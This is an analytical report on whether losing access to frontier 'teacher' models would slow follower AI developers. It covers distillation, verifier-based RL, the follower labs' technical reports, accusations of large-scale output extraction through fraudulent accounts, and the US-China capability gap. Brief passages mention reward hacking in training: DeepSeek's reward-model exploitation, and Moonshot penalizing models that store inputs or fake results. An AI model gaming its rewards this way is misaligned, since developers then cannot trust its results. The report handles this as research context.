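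Rare subjects disappear mostly because of sampling. If 1% of a dataset's documents concern a rare subject, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. In that case, a model trained only on the sample won't learn about the subject, and neither will any model trained on its output. Larger samples slow the loss, but each generation adds another chance for something to disappear.

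This happens when each generation's data replaces the last. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data, the deterioration was much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when the old data stays and the new data joins it. Their paper, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, contains a proof for linear regression. If $E$ is the error after the first round of training, the error after $n$ rounds of replacement is $nE$. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

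$$E\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E \approx 1.64\,E$$

After ten rounds, the error is ten times as large with replacement but at most 1.55 times as large with accumulation. Experiments with small language models, image generators and models of molecules showed the same contrast.

Checking the new data also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even an imperfect verifier could prevent the deterioration by selecting the better outputs. RLVR and *STaR* use similar selection: RLVR rewards only answers that pass a check, and *STaR* keeps only those that do.

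An access cut is therefore unlikely to cause model collapse. Followers would still have their human-written text and stored teacher outputs, and could check many of the answers their own models wrote. The more realistic danger is the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues measured, where a model improves on average but stops finding unusual solutions. This could matter most to a follower that trained several generations of models, each on the previous one's outputs, because a model can't learn a solution from outputs that don't contain it.

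### From mathematics to long agentic work

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and problems with answers that a program can check in seconds. The small models probably make training without a teacher look less effective than it would be at the scale a leading follower would use. DeepSeek's smallest models gained little from reinforcement learning while its largest gained a lot, and larger models also gained more in *Absolute Zero*. Using problems that are easy to check probably makes training without a teacher look more effective than it would be on other tasks.

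R1 improved much more in math than in software engineering. On AIME, it scored 79.8%, twice the score of DeepSeek-V3, a version of the same base model without this reasoning training. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, it scored 49.2%, compared with V3's 42.0%. Guo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software tasks because evaluating them takes so long. The small gain therefore reflects a lack of training rather than a failed attempt. Thinking Machines has since trained a model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, so the obstacle was practical.

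Much of the difficulty with long tasks is still the time and computing they require. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had taken an hour, running 10,000 at a time would have required 22 days, with a separate working environment for each attempt. Long tasks also produce fewer successes to learn from. An agent that performs each of 100 necessary steps correctly 95% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, finishes only 0.6% of its tasks. A group of 16 attempts would include a success only 9% of the time. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, and developers can give partial credit or start with shorter tasks. Even so, example solutions are probably more useful for long tasks than for competition mathematics.

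Verifiers are also less reliable. A program can pass every test and still be badly designed, and no simple check can establish that a market analysis is sound. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when the reward came from a model of user preferences, too many training steps led to reward hacking, so DeepSeek used these rewards only for the last 400 steps. Followers can build better graders themselves, but this takes skilled people and repeated testing, even with access to a leading model's outputs.

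Losing access to teachers would therefore probably do little harm in mathematics and competitive programming, where a strong base model can find and check its own solutions. It would do more harm in long agentic work, at least until followers had built enough environments and collected enough successful attempts of their own. They could shorten that period by using open-weight agents as teachers, unless, like Moonshot, they already had the best open-weight agent.

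## What followers' own training reports show

Losing a teacher would probably hurt followers most on long agentic tasks, so how they fare would depend heavily on whether they can build environments and verifiers on a large scale. Technical reports from several followers suggest that they already do. An access cut would most directly affect the example solutions that followers train on before reinforcement learning, but the reports give less detail about who or what wrote them.

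### Specialist models as teachers

The more than ten teachers mentioned in DeepSeek V4's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), were DeepSeek's own models, not mostly American ones as has been claimed. DeepSeek trained separate versions of its base model for fields such as mathematics, coding and agentic work. Each version first imitated examples from its field and then went through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained a single student model to combine the specialists' skills.

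In this last step, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the relevant specialist supplies its probabilities for every next token. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}), \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. Suppose the student gives a correct next step a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The correct step contributes −0.24 to the sum and the wrong one +0.55, for a total of 0.31. The total falls to zero when the two models agree, and the student pays most for steps that the specialist considers unlikely.

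Neither Claude nor GPT could have been a teacher in this step. DeepSeek compares probabilities for its whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and reconstructs them from each teacher's internal states, which no closed model's API provides. In the earlier step, the specialists imitated examples that DeepSeek describes as high-quality and specific to each field, but it doesn't name their source. If some came from Claude, the specialists would have passed on what they learned from it, even though DeepSeek could truthfully call every teacher its own.

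Several developers now teach their models this way. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares some of them, and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes Moonshot's version:

| Model | Teachers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Larger Qwen models | Improving smaller models |
| GLM-5 | Earlier versions of GLM-5 | Recovering skills lost in later training |
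| DeepSeek V4 | More than ten specialists | Combining their skills |
| Kimi K3 | Nine models, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort | Combining skills and effort levels |

*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says Moonshot built all nine of Kimi K3's teacher models itself. The survey also lists Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models with a similar final step, so the technique isn't limited to China.

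A follower without access to a stronger outside model can therefore still use its own specialist models as teachers, since a specialist can beat the general model in its field. But this kind of distillation only combines and preserves skills that the specialists have already acquired through reinforcement learning or from somebody's example solutions.

### Building tasks and checks

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how MiniMax, a follower, makes coding tasks. MiniMax starts with GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It keeps those that the project accepted and that come with suitable tests. For each one, an AI agent then builds a working copy of the software, revising the build instructions until the program runs.

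For a pull request that fixes a bug, MiniMax looks for tests that fail before the fix and pass afterward, and for tests that pass both times, which catch new bugs introduced by a repair. It keeps the task if the original programmer's fix passes them all. Its own model then attempts the repair and is rewarded based on the test results. MiniMax also plants more bugs to get several tasks from one pull request. This method never needs a stronger model to solve the problem, because a human programmer already has.

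Z.ai used a similar method to build more than 10,000 coding environments in nine programming languages, according to *GLM-5* (2026), along with thousands of tasks that an agent completes through the command line. For web research, it collected over two million pages and generated questions that require evidence from several of them. It discarded questions that a model without search tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, and those that an early search agent solved in a few steps. Weaker models can do this sort of filtering, so it would still work if access to teacher models were cut.

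Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers for agents, while training and evaluating Kimi K3. An agent's sandbox is idle for about 98% of its life while the model generates text, so Moonshot built software that can pause a sandbox in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49. Moonshot also limited each experiment with million-token tasks to a few hundred chips. DeepSeek can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once on a single cluster. These figures measure different things, so they don't show which developer is ahead, and a sandbox is not the same as a training attempt. Still, R1-Zero needed only 5.3 million answers, none of which required a sandbox with tools, so followers' capacity for agentic training has clearly grown a lot since January 2025.

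Tasks that can't be checked automatically remain harder to train on. For these, DeepSeek writes scoring guides and has the model being trained also act as the grader, while training it to judge better. It says this takes only a small set of human annotations. Moonshot assumes that its models will try to cheat. When a model writes code for AI chips, for example, the reward system compares the code's speed with that of expert code and penalizes tricks such as storing the inputs. A web project scores zero if it fails to build or fakes its result.

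A follower may not need a separate training environment for every skill. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that more reinforcement learning on coding agents also improved the model's mathematics and general reasoning. If that holds for larger models, a follower could make up for some missing teacher data by training heavily in the field where results are easiest to check.

### Progress in pretraining

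Some of the best evidence of home-grown progress comes from DeepSeek's tests of its base models on factual questions, without reasoning or fine-tuning. On SimpleQA Verified, DeepSeek-V3.2's base model scored 28% and V4 Pro's scored 55%. On another test of stored knowledge, the score rose from 27% to 63%. Most of the improvement probably came from V4 Pro's size. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with V3.2's 671 billion. V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and was trained on nearly as much text as V4 Pro, scored only 30% and 34% on the two tests.

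Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 needs about 2.5 times less training computation to predict text as well as *Kimi K2* (2025), its predecessor from a year earlier. Moonshot attributes this to changes in the model's design, data and training recipe together, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from original research. Moonshot also no longer starts from an existing vision model such as SigLIP, as developers commonly do. It trained its own from scratch, which performed equally well, according to Diogenes / Oratis, in *Kimi K3*.

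Given these gains, the follower probably makes some progress of its own, though the gains depend heavily on its supply of chips.

### Where a leading model still helps

Z.ai is unusually open about using its competitors' models. For GLM-5's reinforcement learning, it looked for mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models" could. It names GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as examples of these teachers.

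This method uses the frontier model sparingly. GLM-5 attempts a problem 32 times each time the problem appears in training, while the teacher needs to solve it only once or a few times, before training begins. Lambert's objection to having a frontier model grade tens of millions of attempts therefore doesn't apply. The teacher's success shows that a problem is difficult but possible. Without that evidence, a developer may waste computing on problems that are far too hard or have a wrong answer key.

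Z.ai has other ways to find such problems. It already buys some from annotation companies, which could supply worked solutions, and it could run its own model many more times. It could also keep using the problems it had already selected. But an old teacher can only identify problems it can solve itself, so GPT-5.2 would be useless for this purpose once a new GLM model could solve everything GPT-5.2 can.

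Followers also use leading models as judges. Z.ai scores its search agents with OpenAI's o3-mini because it agreed most closely with human graders and open models could introduce systematic bias. Losing such a judge would make it harder to tell which of two training methods had worked. Human graders could limit the damage, which would not be visible in any dataset.

Other borrowing needs no access to a model, so it could continue after an access cut. GLM-5 can think between its actions, a feature that Z.ai credits to Anthropic's public documentation. Moonshot trains Kimi K3 in a configurable framework that can imitate the Claude Code and OpenAI Codex software, which exposes the model to the conditions in which customers will use it.

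### What replacing a teacher might cost

MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of it went into the final training runs of released models, and compared the two companies with OpenAI. The dollar amounts for final runs and other research below follow from their percentages:

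| Company and period | Research computing | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million (9.6%) | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million (22.6%) | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million (12.3%) | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax, for example, tried to reduce the compute needed for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. It trained several variants on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. On one test of long documents, the score fell from 90 to 72, and MiniMax went back to the standard design.

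If followers save on experiments by learning from the leaders, final runs should take a larger share of their spending. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not. MiniMax is a doubtful case because its final runs include an expensive video model. Without that model, its share falls to about 12%, though this is a lower bound because the research spending still includes work on video. The estimates have wide margins of error, and three companies are too few to show a pattern.

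The figures do show where the cost of losing a teacher would fall. A follower would still carry out roughly the same final training run. It would have to generate more of its own data and perhaps test more ideas before that run. If final runs take a share $f$ of the budget and everything else becomes $m$ times as expensive for each model, the total cost is multiplied by

$$f + (1-f)\,m$$

If losing its teachers doubled the cost of everything else, MiniMax's total costs would rise by 77%, from $141 million to $250 million. On a fixed budget, a company that had released a major model every six months would then need ten and a half months for each release. If the cost of everything else rose by only 20%, it would need about seven months. Z.ai's figures give 11 months in the first case and seven in the second.

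The lower figure seems closer to the truth, at least for work like MiniMax's in 2025, because a teacher's answers can replace synthetic data but can't show which form of attention works best. A follower that relied on a teacher for most of its agentic data could face a larger increase. The calculation also leaves out wages and payments to human experts, and it assumes that computing remains available at the same price.

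### Followers as one another's teachers

A follower that loses access to Claude can use another follower's model instead, as Thinking Machines chose to do for Inkling. Public datasets of Kimi K2.5's answers, including its reasoning, are already online. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American companies also build directly on Chinese open-weight models. A company that further trains a finished base model gets far more than a distiller does, because it skips pretraining.

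Amazon's Ergo was behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's December measure, so Amazon could lose access to every closed model and still have Kimi as a teacher better than Ergo. Mistral is in a similar position because its Large 4 also trails Kimi.

Even the leading follower could learn something from the others, because open-weight models have different strengths. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on another new family of open models, compares several. GLM-5.2 was far ahead of the other open-weight models on CritPt, a test of advanced scientific problems. Inkling scored highest on factual knowledge, and MiniMax-M3 was best at avoiding made-up answers. A developer could choose a different teacher for each subject, much as DeepSeek does with its own specialists.

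The developers of open-weight teachers can't close a user's account or hide the model's reasoning. But a follower can't directly copy a teacher's full token probabilities if the two models have different vocabularies. DeepSeek V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, for example, while MiniMax-M2's has 200,064. The follower would have to translate between the vocabularies or train on the teacher's text, as it does with a closed model.

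Followers share methods as well as outputs. Kimi K3 uses a technique from DeepSeek-V2 to compress the data the model stores while processing a long document, and improves on DeepSeek-V3's way of spreading work across parts of the model. Moonshot in turn released the sandbox software it used for Kimi K3's reinforcement learning. According to Diogenes / Oratis, six code repositories came with permissive licenses, while the model's weights have a more restrictive one.

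An access cut aimed at closed American models would therefore do the least harm to developers well behind the best open-weight model. Even one developer could undermine the cut by keeping its access to Claude or GPT and releasing its model's weights, since others could learn from that model a few months later. But followers depend on one another's willingness to publish, and if Moonshot and Z.ai stopped releasing their best weights, a cut would hurt the other followers considerably more.

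### Omissions and contaminated data

Developers publish technical reports partly to promote their models, and they have little to gain from admitting that they trained on a competitor's outputs, especially when leading companies forbid it. Z.ai's remark about GPT-5.2 and Gemini is credible for that reason. If a report doesn't mention outside outputs, the developer may have used none or may not have disclosed them.

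Outsiders can check only some of what the developers describe. For example, anyone can download Moonshot's sandbox software and measure how quickly it pauses. But the repository contains no reinforcement learning code, and it can't show which examples Kimi K3 was trained to imitate before that stage. To check that, an auditor would need the training data and a record of where each part came from.

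The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Kimi K3's poor results in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. This is plausible for hacking, because a leading model that refuses questions on the subject gives followers little to copy. The argument is weaker for mathematics, because small models have gained more from a teacher's reasoning there than in most other subjects. Moonshot may also have put less effort into both fields.

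Even if a developer never queried a closed model, its own model may have learned from one through AI-written web pages, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero may have. DeepSeek filters out web pages that look mass-produced, and Z.ai tries to keep AI-generated text out of at least some of its pretraining documents, but neither can catch everything. Denain and Wu mention a test in which GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude. They give the result little weight because the model could have picked up the habit from ordinary web pages.

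The most informative evidence would be a comparison of two versions of the same large model, one trained with an outside teacher's outputs and one without. Few companies would pay to train a flagship model twice for this comparison. Without it, these reports can show that followers have the means to train without an outside teacher, but not how much worse the resulting models would be.

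## Records of how much followers take from frontier models

Followers' technical reports seldom disclose whose outputs they train on, but the companies that run the teacher models can fill in some of this because they see much of the traffic those models receive. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported that other developers were collecting their models' answers on a large scale. American security agencies later accused more companies of doing the same.

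### What the leaders reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding and software tool use. Moonshot also wanted those skills, along with data analysis, image understanding and computer operation, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek collected reasoning on many kinds of tasks and had Claude grade answers against scoring guides. It also asked for uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to avoid censored topics. MiniMax's and Moonshot's choices fit the experimental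 evidence that teachers help most with long agentic work.

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued outputs from new models, which it would lose if its access were cut. But redirecting requests takes little effort, and more than half went elsewhere, so the episode doesn't show how much better the new outputs were as training data.

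Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

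OpenAI has made similar accusations with less detail. In February, it told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models' capabilities. It also said other Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would help them build competitors, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign aimed at its reasoning models and linked the core of the campaign to Moonshot. OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Google counted over 100,000 requests to Gemini in a single campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

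The widest accusation came on 8 September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Their joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's progress in AI, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

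### How reliable the counts are

The companies and agencies that made these accusations also have policy goals that the accusations support. Anthropic favors restrictions on chip exports to China, and it argued in its February post that people unaware of the distillation would take followers' rapid progress as proof that the restrictions don't work. The agencies' advisory refers to two White House memoranda, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as part of a broader push by the administration. These interests don't make the counts false, and Anthropic gave some reasons for its attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against that company's product plans. But it did not publish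 the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them.

No court has tested the evidence. American companies have lobbied governments instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a case, according to an intellectual-property specialist in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

Anthropic's figures may understate how much followers took, because Anthropic may have missed some campaigns and did not count what followers collected from GPT, Gemini and other models. The figures could also be too high if they include requests unrelated to training. Anthropic acknowledges that the networks supplying these accounts also carried ordinary customers' traffic, and the agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, which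 is not distillation.

At least one claim in the advisory can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 appeared. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 to train later models, but then the advisory gives the wrong dates or names the wrong student models.

Moonshot's listed teachers include gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. Moonshot could run that model on its own computers, so it would keep the model even if its access to American models were cut off completely. A list of every American model that a follower has used therefore overstates what the follower could lose.

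### Converting exchanges into training data

An exchange can be one line or a long program. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each, which makes Moonshot's and MiniMax's combined total roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the supervised fine-tuning set for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. Lambert considers a set ten times as large very reasonable. The same assumption gives these figures for each developer:

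| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 6.5 to 16 |
| Alibaba-affiliated operators | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | 14 to 36 |

Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model. He considered 150,000 samples little more than an experiment, probably by a small team that most of the company didn't know about. The scoring guides could in principle have supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, but he thought this extremely unlikely because DeepSeek had spread its requests so widely.

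The small number of exchanges does not by itself show that they mattered little to DeepSeek. DeepSeek used only thousands of cold-start examples for R1, and Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, which is close to the upper figure for DeepSeek in the table. If all 150,000 exchanges had been solutions to tasks that DeepSeek's models could not solve, they might have been valuable. But many had another purpose, such as grading answers or rewording political questions, and this is a better reason to think they mattered little. This reasoning applies only to Claude, because OpenAI gave no figure for DeepSeek's use of its models.

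MiniMax's share is much harder to dismiss because it's large enough to make up an entire fine-tuning set, and MiniMax used it for two closely related skills. Lambert thought the combined total, most of it MiniMax's, could meaningfully improve a model's later training. MiniMax's share was also probably cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, its 130 to 325 billion tokens would cost $1.3 million to $3.3 million, or about 1% to 2% of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. Generating similar data in-house takes a lot of hardware. Lambert and his colleagues used millions of hours of chip time to make Olmo 3's synthetic data, much of it on a government supercomputer.

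The number of useful tokens may be far smaller than the table suggests, because agentic requests repeat a lot of earlier text. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to fix a program, adding 1,000 tokens at each step, and every request includes all the earlier text. The average exchange is then about 50,000 tokens long but contains only 1,000 new ones. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were all like this, they would hold about 13 billion tokens of distinct text from 130,000 tasks, less than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Anthropic did not explain what it counts as an exchange. The agencies' "billions of tokens" would fit this lower total better than Lambert's, though the phrase is too vague to show which is right.

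### Volume and effect

Training on some teacher models' answers makes a student model worse, and Lambert describes distilling well as a research problem. He concludes that Anthropic is right to be concerned, but that distillation isn't a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve after pretraining. He also doubts that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

The counts don't match the developers' standing either. Lambert and Brand's July ranking put Moonshot at the top, with DeepSeek and Alibaba just behind. Yet MiniMax had generated almost four times as many recorded exchanges as Moonshot and nearly 90 times as many as DeepSeek. If volume were the main reason some followers do better than others, MiniMax should have ranked above both.

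That comparison is weak evidence, since it covers four companies with different budgets over different periods. MiniMax might have been much further behind without Claude, and DeepSeek might have relied on a teacher whose owner published no counts. Still, the comparison is a reason not to use the number of exchanges as a measure of dependence. The records show that one form of the spillover in the earlier equation exists and is large, but they don't show how many points a year it adds.

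### How common the practice is

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Chinese companies have developed software to automate distillation and have specialists who prepare the training material.

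Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described an early project in November 2024, in which they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, another team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, working with the food-delivery company Meituan, used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents that program together.

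The people doing the distilling wrote many of these documents, which makes them more convincing in one respect than the leaders' accusations. They also show that a teacher doesn't have to be new, since GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. But the students in the academic projects were mostly small or specialized, so the papers provide a lot of evidence about how widespread distillation is in China and little about what it contributes to a model like Kimi K3. Government documents encourage distillation to spread AI through industry, especially manufacturing, but don't instruct companies to distill American models.

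In the Reuters story, an American official familiar with talks between the two governments in July said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Neither side offered a figure. The official's claim depends on how far behind Chinese models would be if they had never learned from American ones, and the published records contain no estimate of that. The developers' reply is easier to support, since technical reports from DeepSeek, Moonshot and others describe large improvements in pretraining and reinforcement learning that a collection of Claude's answers could not have provided. But "one factor among several" could mean a tenth of a follower's progress or half of it.

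### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument became much more public after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. American officials accused the company of building the model with covertly distilled American technology. They also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of these chips in Thailand, probably for training, according to Asia Times. The September advisory stated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. It listed mathematics, software engineering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the capabilities Moonshot had distilled from American models.

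*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported a week after the launch that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation outright and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Distillation may be widespread, but that would not support the ministry's denial.

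The dates limit what Claude Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the Commerce Department imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to disable it worldwide. Moonshot had between about three days and five weeks to collect Fable 5's answers before announcing Kimi K3, depending on when access returned. By then, Moonshot must have finished most or all of the pretraining for the three-trillion-parameter model. Fable 5's answers could have improved Kimi K3's fine-tuning or supplied problems for reinforcement learning, but they can't explain the model's basic knowledge or efficient design.

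At the rate Anthropic reported for the Alibaba-affiliated operators, Moonshot could have collected 1.9 million exchanges in three days. That would be a useful amount. On Lambert's assumption, it is 19 to 48 billion tokens, about as much as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set or somewhat more. There is no public evidence that Moonshot worked that fast.

Both sides could be partly right. Moonshot has published enough of its methods and software to show that it does substantial research of its own, but it could also have trained on Claude's answers. Given Anthropic's detailed account in February, it probably did so for some of its models. The charge that Fable 5 made an important difference to Kimi K3 is much less well supported. The officials' claim about chips weakens that charge slightly, because extra computing power could also explain the model's strength.

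### Start-ups and companies with their own data

Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three that Anthropic had accused of distillation in February. He argues that distillation is mainly a quick way to make up for a shortage of data. This would explain why all three were independent start-ups, which have no parent company to supply data. Developers inside large technology companies can draw on what the rest of the business collects, such as ByteDance's enormous supply of video or Xiaomi's data on how people use its devices.

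Start-ups also had trouble buying training examples. Xu found no Chinese equivalent of the American companies that pay engineers and consultants to write and check them. One team had tried local suppliers but gave up because the quality was poor.

Xu noted that Anthropic had not accused any laboratory inside a large Chinese company, but that soon changed with the letter about Alibaba. Anthropic attributed more exchanges to Alibaba's affiliates than to the three start-ups combined, even though Alibaba has its own shopping and payment data. The agencies also wrote that Alibaba used American models to improve customer-service dialogue, for which it presumably already has plenty of data. Records of what customers bought or asked for may be a poor substitute for examples of an agent solving a difficult programming problem.

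Xu's weaker claim, that large companies need distillation less, could still hold. Alibaba may have collected so much because it could afford to, while a start-up that collected fewer exchanges may have had no good alternative. A large company can instead hire specialists or generate more synthetic data on its own computers. The number of exchanges a follower collected doesn't show how hard they would be to replace.

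The difference between start-ups and large companies may also be temporary. Xu thinks the training data business is easy to enter and that Chinese suppliers will do so once developers want to pay. Lambert and Brand were already hearing of new suppliers in July.

Western followers hardly appear in these records. Lambert points out that training on the outputs of another developer's model is common everywhere, and that he knew of no action against smaller developers who did it. Anthropic's February post and the agencies' advisory name only Chinese companies. American and European start-ups can usually buy access to Claude or GPT openly, though the terms of service restrict using the outputs to build a competing model. The lack of accusations against them therefore doesn't show that they depend less on teacher models.

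## Episodes when the frontier slowed or access narrowed

Frontier progress has slowed before, and leading developers have restricted access to their models, so we can compare how followers fared. A follower that makes much of its own progress should keep improving when the frontier pauses and slow only a little when it loses access to a teacher model, while one that depends on the leaders should slow down in both cases. These episodes are only rough natural experiments, because other things changed at the same time. Most of the data compare American with Chinese models, though Mistral and Meta provide a useful contrast.

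### The gap between American and Chinese models

An October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, puts the gap at about 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. SCSP estimated these values by eye from a chart. Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 give a more detailed path:

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
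|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Baichuan2-13B (102.6) | 24 |
| 24 September 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Qwen-14B (112.6) | 14 |
| 7 May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) | DeepSeek-V2 (124.6) | 3 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 (142.7) | Qwen2.5-72B (129.1) | 14 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 3 |
| 25 July 2025 | o3-pro (147.5) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | 3 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | 7 |
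| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 11 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5 |

The gap fell twice between 2023 and 2025 before rising again. It was already down to 3 points in May 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1. It widened to 14 points with o1 and fell back to 3 with R1, so the two low points need separate explanations.

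The starting figure also exaggerates how far behind China was. The gap shrank by 10 points in 18 days because Alibaba released a better model than Baichuan's, so the drop is a poor measure of national progress. Epoch AI's estimate for Baichuan2-13B is also uncertain, with a 90% interval 18 points wide.

### The slow year after GPT-4

The public frontier slowed after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. GPT-4 kept the highest score for almost a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. In the year before GPT-4, the best public score had risen by about 7 points, according to an older edition of the index. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% around April 2024. The exact size of the slowdown is uncertain because OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored 4 points lower than the original. A plateau in released models doesn't show that the leaders' research had stalled.

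If the frontier had advanced at its later pace of 14 points a year, and Chinese developers had improved exactly as they did, the gap in May 2024 would have been 10 or 11 points instead of 3. The slow frontier therefore accounts for 7 or 8 points of the fall in the gap. That is about two-thirds of the fall if measured from 24 September 2023, but only two-fifths if measured from 6 September.

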